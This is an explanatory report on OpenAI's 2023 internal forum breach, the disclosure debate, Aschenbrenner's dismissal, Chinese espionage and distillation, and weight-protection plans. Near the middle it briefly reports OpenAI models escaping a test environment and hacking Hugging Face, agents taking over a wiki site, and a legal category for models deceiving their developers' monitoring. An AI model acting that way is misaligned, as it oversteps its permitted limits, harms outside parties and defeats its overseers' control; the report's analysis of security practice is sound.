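# OpenAI's 2023 internal breach and its later statements on securing advanced AI

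## The 2023 breach: what was taken and who was told

In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its AI technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board of directors, but they did not tell the public or the police. The New York Times reported the breach on July 4, 2024.

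The theft was modest by the standards of computer crime. The intruder took no customer records and, according to every published account, no AI model. The breach matters because it exposed ideas behind the company's models, and it is far from clear that a leading AI company can keep such ideas from its rivals as well as it can protect a finished model. A model can stay on a few closely guarded machines, but employees share the ideas behind it all day in messages and documents.

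### What OpenAI had to protect

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late 2022, with Microsoft as its main backer, and in March 2023 it released GPT-4, then one of the most capable AI models. Around the time of the breach, OpenAI was deliberately withholding technical details of a kind that AI laboratories had often published before. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method, and OpenAI cited both competition and safety as its reasons.

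A company like OpenAI guards its model weights, source code, training data and algorithmic secrets, and each can leak in a different way.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the files containing them can run the model. Because a large model has so many weights, a thief must get into the storage and then move a lot of data out, which defenders can watch for. An employee with the right access could also copy them.

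Source code is the software that trains and runs the models. Many engineers need it every day, so a single compromised account may be enough to expose it. In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, needed less than 72 hours to get from a flaw in OpenAI's public community forum to its main internal code repository, according to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026). They proposed one harmless change as proof and stopped. Plumb wrote that they stopped short of reading the source code, but 张, relaying the Wall Street Journal, wrote that they read files in the repository (*3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*). OpenAI's review found "limited" reading of repository metadata and code changes.

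Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. It can leak from the company's own storage or from the suppliers who collect and prepare it. In *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, Jackson (2024) interviewed Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, who listed sources of training data among the things hackers want from AI firms, along with models, technical research and commercial information.

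Algorithmic secrets are unpublished ideas and methods for building better models. They are the hardest of these assets to protect because they can leak through a chat message, a design document, or an engineer who changes jobs, without anyone copying a model. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and on Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. Code can also contain algorithmic secrets. By 张's account, the repository that Hacktron reached includes secrets that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient, but no weights.

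A thief who steals model weights gets a working copy of one model, which newer models will overtake. Algorithmic secrets don't include a working model, and a thief without chips, data and skilled staff can do little with them. But a rival laboratory with all three can apply a good idea to every model it trains from then on.

### The sequence of events and the evidence for it

Dey and Timsina (2024), in *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports*, summarized the Times's account for Reuters. The hacker got into OpenAI's messaging systems and stole details from discussions of its latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where the company houses and builds its AI, where the weights would presumably be stored. Executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they decided not to announce it publicly and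 did not notify federal law enforcement. Published accounts give no exact date for the intrusion. The Blaze dated the hack to April 2023, probably by confusing it with the meeting.

Nearly all of this comes from two people familiar with the incident, whom the Times did not name. OpenAI has confirmed much less on the record. A spokesperson told Jackson that the company had informed its board and employees the year before, and added, "we identified and fixed the underlying issue and continue to invest in security." One can conclude from this that the incident happened, that staff and directors heard of it in 2023, and that OpenAI found and fixed a fault. The spokesperson did not mention the forum, the stolen material, the hacker or the reasons for keeping the breach quiet.

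Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had written a memo warning that foreign powers could steal the company's secrets, and Fortune (2024) reported that the breach led him to send a memo to the board. But according to CryptoSlate, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board before Aschenbrenner joined. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Aschenbrenner places a "major security incident" a few weeks after he first circulated his memo inside the company. The published accounts do not settle whether this was the same incident. If both he and OpenAI have their dates right, it was a second one, about which the public knows nothing. If there was only one, at least one of them has the dates wrong.

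Nobody has publicly identified the hacker or explained the method; an "underlying issue" could be a stolen password, a software flaw or a badly set permission. It is also unknown how many posts the hacker read or copied, how long the hacker had access, and what happened to the material afterward.

These gaps make it hard to judge the size of the loss. TechCrunch, in a comment relayed by The Blaze, considered the theft minor compared with what the hacker could have reached, such as models in progress, internal systems and secret roadmaps. That ranking is reasonable, but the forum threads may themselves contain a good part of a roadmap. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* described the forum as a place where employees discussed upcoming technologies and features. Without seeing the threads, an outsider cannot tell whether the hacker got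 casual conversation or a method that a team had spent a year finding.

### The reasons for silence

The executives reportedly made their decision because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and the incident therefore posed no threat to national security. These reasons are also second-hand. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* attributes the point about customers and partners to the same two anonymous sources.

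The strongest argument for not disclosing the breach publicly is that no customer data was reported stolen. Data-breach laws exist mainly to warn people whose personal information has leaked, and on the reported facts there were no customers to warn. OpenAI's conduct that spring was consistent with this rule. When a ChatGPT bug exposed some users' payment details in March 2023, the company published an account of it within days. But the argument covers only the need to warn customers, and a competitor or a government could still have gained something from OpenAI's research.

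The belief that the hacker was a private individual is weaker. It may well have been correct, and OpenAI may have had good evidence for it, but none of that evidence is public. "No known ties" means only that no ties had been found. A private hacker can also sell or give away what he takes, so even a confident identification of the intruder would not have told OpenAI who else read the material. Kolochenko told Jackson that both mercenaries and state-backed groups were going after AI companies.

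OpenAI probably could not have known with any certainty where the material went. Server logs, if they are complete, can show which pages an account opened and how much data it downloaded, but not what happens to the text once it is on someone else's computer. A rival that used a stolen idea would also leave few traces, since research groups often arrive at similar methods independently. Even if OpenAI had recovered the files, it would have had to rely on the hacker's word that no other copies existed.

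That leaves national security, which depends on both who the hacker was and what the posts contained. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of the rival AI company Anthropic, gave the executives some support in 2024. Tech.co's *Why Did OpenAI Keep Its 2023 Hack Secret From The Public?* reported that when asked whether it could be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned such technology, she answered "No, probably not". She then allowed that a theft might speed up a bad actor's work later, though she called this "really speculative". With algorithmic secrets, that later effect matters most, because they are used to build the next model. Around the same time, OpenAI was also declining to publish the design of GPT-4, partly on safety grounds. It is hard to argue that such details are too sensitive to publish but that their theft is of no concern to the government. The stolen posts may have contained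 no such details, which would have been a better reason for not disclosing the breach than any of those reported.

A public notice would have embarrassed OpenAI, which had just released its most important product and was asking businesses to trust it with their data. A notice issued before the repair was complete might also have drawn other attackers to the same forum. That risk was a reason to wait weeks, but it does not explain a delay of more than a year, because once the fault was fixed, a short notice without technical detail would have taught an attacker very little.

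A confidential report to the FBI would have had far fewer drawbacks than telling the public, and it might have shown whether the executives were right about the hacker. Federal investigators can obtain court orders for internet providers' records and compare an intruder's methods with those in other cases. A private company can do little of this. OpenAI's decision not to call the FBI is harder to defend than its decision not to tell the public, because the company used its belief about the hacker as a reason not to seek help that could have tested that belief. According to Jackson's account of the Times story, some employees worried at the time that the breach revealed a weakness that state-sponsored hackers could exploit later.

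### Whether a company would have to report it today

In 2023 no AI-specific law required developers to report the theft of their research. California and the European Union have since introduced rules on incidents at the companies building the most capable models.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

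- unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, if it "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from the materialization of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

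Stolen discussions do not fit any of these. They are not weights, and nobody was hurt. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers more than a billion dollars of damage to property, including intangible property such as trade secrets, but only if the damage comes from something a frontier model does, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A person reading a staff forum is therefore outside the definition, however valuable the posts were. A fall in the value of the company's shares would not count either, since lost equity value is not property damage, according to an analysis from the California Assembly.

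The threshold for reporting stolen weights is nearly as high. Even if a thief copied OpenAI's best model in full, the weights clause would not require the company to report it unless someone died or was injured as a result. Lawmakers amended the bill to narrow certain incident categories to those that actually result in harm, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The statute does require large developers to publish their cybersecurity practices for unreleased model weights, but that provision does not mention research ideas. Even a reportable theft might not become public, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, aggregated information, starting in 2027.

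The European rules are broader and vaguer. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to send an initial report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to "a serious cybersecurity breach", which includes the exfiltration of model weights. The glossary extends exfiltration to include access to or transfer of "weights or associated assets of a model from their secure storage" by an unauthorized actor.

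On the most natural reading of the code, a repeat of the 2023 breach would not have to be reported to the AI Office, while a theft of weights probably would. One could argue that a detailed discussion of how a particular model works is an associated asset of that model. The code lends this some support, because signatories agree to interpret its terms in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. But a chat forum open to employees does not fit the usual meaning of secure storage, and general research ideas do not belong to any one model. The duty to report also applies only where the company's model was involved in causing the breach, and in 2023, as far as anyone has reported, the model was only a subject of the employees' discussions. That wording also fits poorly with an ordinary theft of weights, where the model is what is stolen, but there the code's explicit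 reference to exfiltration should prevail. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident, which takes precedence over the code, is based on harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The law firm Latham & Watkins listed the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

Some American politicians want companies to disclose more. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Greg Casar called for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents" (The National, 2026). When OpenAI's agents later turned out to have taken over a wiki site, the company argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing incidents of unintended model behavior (Fortune, 2026). Both cases concern what models do, which is also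 the main concern of the California statute, while there has been less rule-making about people stealing ideas.

OpenAI has voluntarily become more forthcoming. In September 2026, 张 reported, it disclosed several previously unreported security incidents and published a new disclosure policy, and in October it announced that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI can revise its policy whenever it likes, but it is planning to sell shares to the public, which may place it under a firmer duty. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, though OpenAI's executives would decide whether a stolen conversation was material.

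## Staff warnings about Chinese theft, and the evidence since

Some OpenAI employees took the breach as a warning that the Chinese government could do the same thing with more skill. Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He worked on the superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, and he and the company give different reasons.

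### The memo and the dismissal

Aschenbrenner gave his account in Dwarkesh Patel's June 2024 podcast *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He had first shown the memo to a few colleagues and some of the company's leaders, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later, the "major security incident", which may or may not have been the 2023 breach, prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members. He said the board then pressed management about security, and within days management made clear that it was displeased. Human resources gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him that it was racist and unconstructive to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

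OpenAI told employees that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, cited a report by the news site The Information that he had allegedly leaked to journalists. But Aschenbrenner said that when he and others asked what the leak was, the company named a brainstorming document on safety and security. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comment, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. The company said the confidential part was a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything the human brain can do, by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming during its investigation and of discussing policy with outsiders. But he said the company told him that the earlier warning over the memo was the reason it was firing him and not just giving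 him a warning.

He called the dismissal politically motivated. In the Times article, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the security concerns he had raised and "this did not lead to his separation." She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. The article, which ran in Malaysia's The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, does not specify which claims.

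The two accounts may be compatible. OpenAI could regard the shared document as the cause of the dismissal and the memo as background, while Aschenbrenner could be right that the memo was the deciding factor. Neither side has published the warning or the dismissal letter, so outsiders can't tell. Patel, arguing OpenAI's side, suggested that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, and Aschenbrenner admitted that he had not always been diplomatic. Still, a board is supposed to oversee management, and if he describes the warning correctly, OpenAI disciplined an employee for telling directors about a security problem shortly after a security failure.

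### Why ideas might matter before weights

Aschenbrenner made his full argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He conceded that GPT-4's weights were not worth much to China without the methods used to build the model. He expected weights to become critical once a model could do AI research by itself, because a thief could then run many copies of it and catch up very quickly. But researchers would have to find the methods for building such a model years before anyone trained it, and he believed the leading laboratories were already finding them. He therefore argued that a company that waited for a dangerous model before tightening its security would already have lost those methods.

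Like Daniela Amodei, he saw little immediate harm in a theft of 2024 model weights. But she called the later effects speculative, while he thought they were the main danger.

To estimate what the secrets are worth, he started with how fast better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. He put this at about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. The saving compounds to a factor of 10 after two years, about 32 after three and 100 after four.

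If an American laboratory can train a model for $100 million, a rival without the last two years of its methods would need ten times as much computing power, or about $1 billion at the same prices. A rival four years behind would need $10 billion. Aschenbrenner guessed that US export controls on chips roughly tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories, so on his figures one year's worth of leaked methods would roughly offset the controls.

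These figures cover everything a laboratory learns over several years, and a single theft is unlikely to yield that much. If a year's progress came from ten equally useful improvements, each would cut computing costs by about 11 percent. One such improvement would still be worth stealing, because it would make every later training run cheaper, but the gain is much smaller than a tenfold advantage. The calculation also assumes that the rival discovers none of the methods independently.

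Aschenbrenner answered the first point by arguing that computing power can't replace some ideas. He expected laboratories to run short of useful text to train on, a limit he called the "data wall", and thought they would need a new approach to get past it, perhaps one in which models learn by trial and error. A country without that approach would be stuck no matter how many chips it bought.

Patel doubted that stealing such an idea would make much difference. He suggested that Chinese researchers could probably find it themselves if it was simple enough to write on a napkin, and that a spy would have little to copy if it depended on the intuition of a few gifted people. Aschenbrenner replied that the basic approach takes minutes to explain, but many details then have to be right, and he most wanted to protect those details. Huge training runs also require engineering skill, which he expected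 China to develop anyway. Patel also pointed out that inventors often reach the same result at about the same time. Aschenbrenner answered with the example of the German atomic project, which chose the wrong material for its reactor partly because Enrico Fermi, then working in the United States, had kept his measurements secret. He thought secrecy could give the United States a two-year lead.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by trial and error to reason at length before it answers, but kept the details of the method secret. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published an account of how it trained it. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek stole anything from inside OpenAI. The episode is a partial test of Patel's and Aschenbrenner's views, and it fits Patel's at least as well. If competent rivals can reproduce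 a major advance that quickly, stealing a description of it would save them months of work rather than years.

Competitors can also get a laboratory's ideas without theft, through its publications or by hiring its staff. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that until shortly before he wrote, laboratories had published nearly everything, including the basic design of today's language models, and that this was why Chinese companies already had good ones. He thought the end of publication would change that. Job moves are harder to stop. He had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed practically everyone named on the paper about Google's Gemini model to recruit them. As evidence that firms can still keep secrets, he cited quantitative trading firms, whose employees could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. The comparison slightly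 overstates OpenAI's ability to do the same, because trading firms in New York or London often use contracts that keep departing staff away from competitors for months, and California law makes most such contracts void.

### Ordinary security against a state

According to Aschenbrenner, a spy in 2024 hardly needed special skills. He said thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. Companies kept sensitive material on outside software services that were easy to hack, and researchers talked about their work at parties. He thought a private company could fix these weaknesses by itself, well enough to hold off routine industrial espionage.

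Aschenbrenner did not think a company could hold off a state that made AI its top priority. An intelligence service can collect software flaws that nobody else knows about and save them for an important target. It can tamper with equipment before delivery, plant an employee, or threaten an employee's family abroad. A company can't investigate its staff as a government can, or threaten them with prison for leaking secrets. He cited an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably still obtain the weights of an AGI system even after a crash security program by the company that built it. He proposed a government-backed effort with isolated data centers, security clearances and research done in rooms built for classified work.

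William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, gave the Senate a more specific account of the company's weaknesses in September 2024. In his *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that he, or "hundreds of other engineers", could have used to bypass its access controls and take its best models, including GPT-4. He was describing an insider threat to the models' weights. Saunders did not say that anyone had used the vulnerabilities, and he gave no dates, but his mention of GPT-4 means that at least some of the exposure came after OpenAI had trained that model. The 2023 hacker reportedly never reached the systems that held the models. If Saunders is right, an outsider who took over one engineer's account while the vulnerabilities existed might have had a fair chance of reaching them.

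He expected OpenAI to answer that it was improving, but doubted that it would be ready in time. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, had told the Times that the company started investing in security years before ChatGPT. Both statements can be true, because a company can invest in security for years and still leave its best model open to hundreds of people.

Knight also defended hiring from abroad. "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology," he said, while accepting that it carried some risks. According to The Star, federal and California rules bar OpenAI from turning people away because of their nationality. Aschenbrenner's chapter called for vetting and close monitoring of the few dozen people who, he estimated, need to know how a given breakthrough works, not for an end to hiring from abroad. But his stronger measures would also make it harder to employ foreign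 researchers, because US security clearances are generally open only to citizens and much of the field's talent comes from other countries, including China.

### Phishing at OpenAI and an insider at Google

In October 2024, OpenAI reported that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, had tried to phish its employees. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024), the attackers posed as ChatGPT users seeking customer support and attached malware that could have taken screenshots and copied data from a victim's computer. OpenAI said its existing controls had stopped the emails before they reached staff. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) adds that the group had used OpenAI's models to research software vulnerabilities and write code while also phishing governments around the world.

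An intruder who can see an employee's screen can steal algorithmic secrets by reading chats and design documents. The attempt therefore supports Aschenbrenner's claim that hackers linked to China would target the company. It is weaker evidence that they could succeed, because ordinary filters stopped this attack, but OpenAI can report only the attacks it notices. The link to China rests on what OpenAI called a credible source, and the reporting does not show that the group specifically wanted AI research. China's government has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

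Aschenbrenner also pointed to the March 2024 arrest of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, which Aschenbrenner believed probably had the best security of any AI laboratory. Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He took more than 2,000 pages this way between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he was discussing a job as technology chief at one Chinese startup and founding another, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

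A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The trade-secret convictions stood, and each carried up to ten years in prison. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in total (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026) and is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his company, Zhisuan, and four entities of MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in startups (VOA, *US Sanctions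 Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

The case is good evidence of the risk from insiders, but it reveals little about the Chinese state. Much like the hacker at OpenAI, Ding took documents but no model, and he continued for about a year. He was disorganized and still got that much past Google's monitoring, so a trained thief would presumably have found it no harder. Aschenbrenner thought the case was probably a small part of much wider Chinese espionage, but after a full trial the court found too little evidence that Ding had meant to help Beijing.

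### Distillation by Chinese companies

Since 2025, the most frequent American complaint about Chinese AI companies has been distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to another company's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This does not involve a break-in, since the developer can use the same public service as paying customers. The developer gets some of the original model's abilities, often at a small fraction of the cost of developing them, but does not get the weights or learn directly how the original was built.

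OpenAI made the accusation formally on February 12, 2026, in a memo to the House select committee on China. The memo accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of American models, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting around its defenses. On September 30, it published a further post about a distillation campaign. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the same House committee in April that Google, Anthropic and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distilling their models (Mahmood's *Written Testimony*). That month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, named China in a memo on industrial-scale distillation, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

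DeepSeek disputes part of this. Its researchers told the reviewers of their 2025 paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some text written by OpenAI's systems, which is hard to avoid because such text is now so common online. OpenAI is a competitor with an interest in the dispute, but it can see its own traffic, and the other American developers report the same pattern. Large-scale distillation is probably real, but it is unclear how much it contributed to R1.

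Better internal security would not have prevented any of this, because securing offices and vetting staff doesn't stop customers from asking a great many questions, and OpenAI can't stop answering questions without giving up its business. The practice is also some evidence against the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption, which Aschenbrenner quoted with approval, that China was already downloading all American AI research and code every night. Chinese companies with that access would have less reason to disguise their questions to ChatGPT, unless the spies were keeping the material from them.

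### The record on stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by some 30 governments, found no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a leading company's model weights as of December 2025.

This is mildly reassuring about weights, but a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace, and a company that discovered a theft might keep quiet, as OpenAI did about its 2023 breach. The public record is even less informative about the theft of ideas. Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026 without public proof that this had happened. Chinese laboratories obtained or reproduced important methods in that time, but outsiders cannot tell how much came from leaks, distillation or their own research.

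## OpenAI's security plans and the Nakasone appointment, May and June 2024

OpenAI made four security announcements in the spring of 2024. It published a plan for protecting advanced AI on May 3, formed a board committee on safety and security on May 28, described the defenses of its research computers on June 5, and put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), on its board on June 13. The breach had happened more than a year earlier, but the public did not learn of it until July 4. OpenAI did not mention the breach in any of the announcements, and there is no public evidence that it prompted them.

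### Why weights are hard to lock away

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, posted on May 3, 2024, is mainly about model weights. The company expected skilled hackers "with strategic aims" to pursue AI with increasing intensity, and it considered weights a valuable target because they combine the algorithms, data and computing power that went into a model.

OpenAI cannot keep its model weights offline, as cryptocurrency investors do with their keys, and still use them. ChatGPT users' questions must reach a machine that holds the weights, and researchers need the weights on their own computers to develop the next model. Both connections give hackers a way in. Ordinary disk encryption does not solve this, because a computer must decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and an intruder inside that computer could copy them then.

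In its post, OpenAI proposed six measures in addition to ordinary security. It presented them as goals that would take research and investment, so the post is weak evidence of what the company had already installed.

### Encrypting weights for particular chips

OpenAI's first proposal was confidential computing on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted outside the chip and protects it during processing. The technique depends on attestation, a cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and unaltered.

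Suppose OpenAI wants a model to run only on 1,000 GPUs in one data center. It encrypts the weights and stores only the encrypted file. Each GPU has its own secret key, which it uses to sign a report on its identity and software. A server that holds the file's decryption key checks this report. If the chip is genuine, unaltered and one of the 1,000, the server sends it the decryption key in a form that only that chip can read. The GPU then loads the encrypted weights, decrypts them on the chip and runs the model.

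A thief who stole the storage disk would get a file that looks like random data. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to guess. Buying the same model of GPU would not help, because the key server would not send the key to a chip outside the group. Even a hacker who took over the GPU's host computer should find only encrypted weights there. To decrypt them, the hacker would have to attack the key server, deceive the people who decide which chips and programs it accepts, or find a flaw in the chip.

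OpenAI admitted that this was some way off and called success "far from given". Early versions of confidential computing for GPUs were only just reaching the market and needed more work before they could handle many large models at full speed. Researchers had already found vulnerabilities in confidential computing on ordinary processors, and OpenAI expected GPUs to have some too.

Two years later, for *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do next. Confidential computing for weights, code and data ranked fourth in importance, and a separate proposal for tamper-resistant hardware to hold weights ranked eighth. The fourth-place ranking suggests that the experts thought the work on confidential computing was still unfinished. It does not show what any one company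 has installed, and OpenAI listed encryption among its protections for the weights of its Astra model in 2026.

### The other five measures

The second measure was isolation. OpenAI thought the popular idea of an "airgap", complete separation from other networks, was too vague for services that must be connected to something. It wanted AI systems that could work offline where the task allowed, but conceded that this would not suit internet-facing tools. It also wanted tenant isolation strong enough that neither other customers of a shared data center nor the operator's engineers could reach its weights. This mattered because OpenAI rented its research computers from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

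OpenAI proposed protecting data centers with guards, constant monitoring, bans on carrying storage devices in or out, and rules requiring two people for sensitive work. It also wanted research into remote "kill switches" that could isolate a data center or wipe its data after a break-in. The fourth measure was to audit data center operators against security standards written for AI. The fifth was to use AI for defense, which OpenAI said it was already doing by having its models analyze security records too numerous for human analysts to read.

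The last measure was to keep testing the other five and make them overlap. OpenAI assumed that individual controls would fail and wanted the whole system to survive when they did.

### The research computers in June 2024

A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described defenses the company said it had in place. Researchers logged in through Microsoft's Entra ID service, which can detect unusual logins and require extra checks for risky ones. The software that distributed research jobs across the machines gave each user and program only the permissions it needed. OpenAI kept passwords and other credentials in separate key management services, which limited who could retrieve them.

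OpenAI controlled access to sensitive material through an internal service called AccessManager. Researchers needed approval from more than one person to reach the storage that held model weights, and their permission expired after a set time unless renewed. OpenAI had also connected GPT-4 to the service, though humans still made the access decisions. When a user searched for a resource, the model suggested a narrow role that would give access to it, so that people would not request a broad one out of convenience.

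Someone who got past these checks would still have to get the weights out of a research environment that blocked outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. OpenAI connected the weight storage privately to its systems to reduce its exposure to the internet. Several people had to approve changes to the code that ran the infrastructure. OpenAI kept the details of its detection systems secret. It said that an outside consultancy and its own teams had tried to break in, but it did not publish their results.

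These are sensible controls, and several directly address the insider threat. It is less clear how consistently OpenAI applied them. The company wrote that research sometimes required exceptions, and that it used other safeguards to compensate. Saunders gave no dates for the weaknesses he described to the Senate, so they may have predated AccessManager or existed alongside it.

### RAND's five levels

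In May 2024, RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which offers an outside standard for judging security (RAND, 2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. The attackers' budgets in the report are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
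|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

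Insiders have far less money than the other attackers at level 3, but they start with access. Attackers at level 5 have skills years ahead of anything publicly known. RAND said only that a system meeting the level 5 standard "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of their operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for that level, did not appear until 2026.

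OpenAI did not say in either post which level it had reached or was aiming for. Gekker and colleagues estimated that an AI company could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years with its own money. They estimated that level 5, the highest, would take at least five years and require help from national security agencies. By that estimate, a company that started in May 2024 could not reach level 5 before 2029, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that a private company cannot hold off a determined state by itself.

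The 2023 hacker was probably much further down the scale. If OpenAI's executives were right that the person who accessed the company's forum discussions was a private individual without government ties, this was the kind of attacker that the two lowest levels are meant to stop.

### Would these measures have protected the forum?

OpenAI has not published an assessment of whether its 2024 measures would have prevented the 2023 theft. The public does not know how the hacker got in, so outsiders can only infer an answer from a few reported facts.

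Confidential computing would almost certainly have made no difference in the 2023 breach. Employees have to be able to read the forum, so its server must send readable text to anyone who appears to be an employee. Fences and guards at data centers would have helped only if the hacker had physically entered one. Tenant isolation would have helped only if the hacker had come in through the company that hosted the forum or another of its customers.

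Network isolation might have protected the employee forum from the 2023 breach. If employees could open the forum only from company computers on a closed network, a stolen password alone would not have been enough to get in. But OpenAI intended isolation for its most sensitive computing, and people want to read messages at home and on their phones.

An audit could have found the "underlying issue" if it was a badly set permission or a missed software update, although the audits OpenAI was proposing were of its infrastructure suppliers. AI monitoring might have caught an account that opened hundreds of old threads overnight, but it would have struggled to detect an intruder who read at an employee's normal pace. Regular attack exercises might also have exposed the flaw if the testers had thought to test the forum.

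At least four kinds of protection in the May post could therefore have helped if OpenAI had extended them to its messaging systems, but the company designed the plan mainly for model weights and the machines that hold them. Some of the plan's defenses depend on the amount of data stolen. RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes of storage, while a thousand forum posts of five kilobytes each would take up five megabytes, or 1/200,000 of a terabyte. Limits on outgoing data that would stop or expose a theft of weights could easily miss a theft of the posts.

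The controls OpenAI described in June suit a forum better, because unusual-login checks, narrow permissions and expiring access can protect documents as well as models. OpenAI also listed "algorithmic secrets" among the assets its research environment had to protect. But the only part of the post about protecting a particular asset covers model weights, and OpenAI did not say whether the same rules applied to employees' conversations.

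RAND left research ideas out of its 2024 report partly because they are hard to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapted the five levels to ideas with the help of 20 experts. The experts thought even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords and wrong settings, or trick employees, because these methods rely more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

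Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made compartmentalization their central principle: each employee should see only the research that the job requires. This might not have kept the 2023 hacker out, but it would have reduced what the hacker could read from one account. It also hinders research in a way that weight protection mostly doesn't, because researchers get ideas from reading about each other's work. The report's third level, which includes programs against insider threats and formal classification of information, is probably compatible with ordinary corporate life. The top two levels could mean isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

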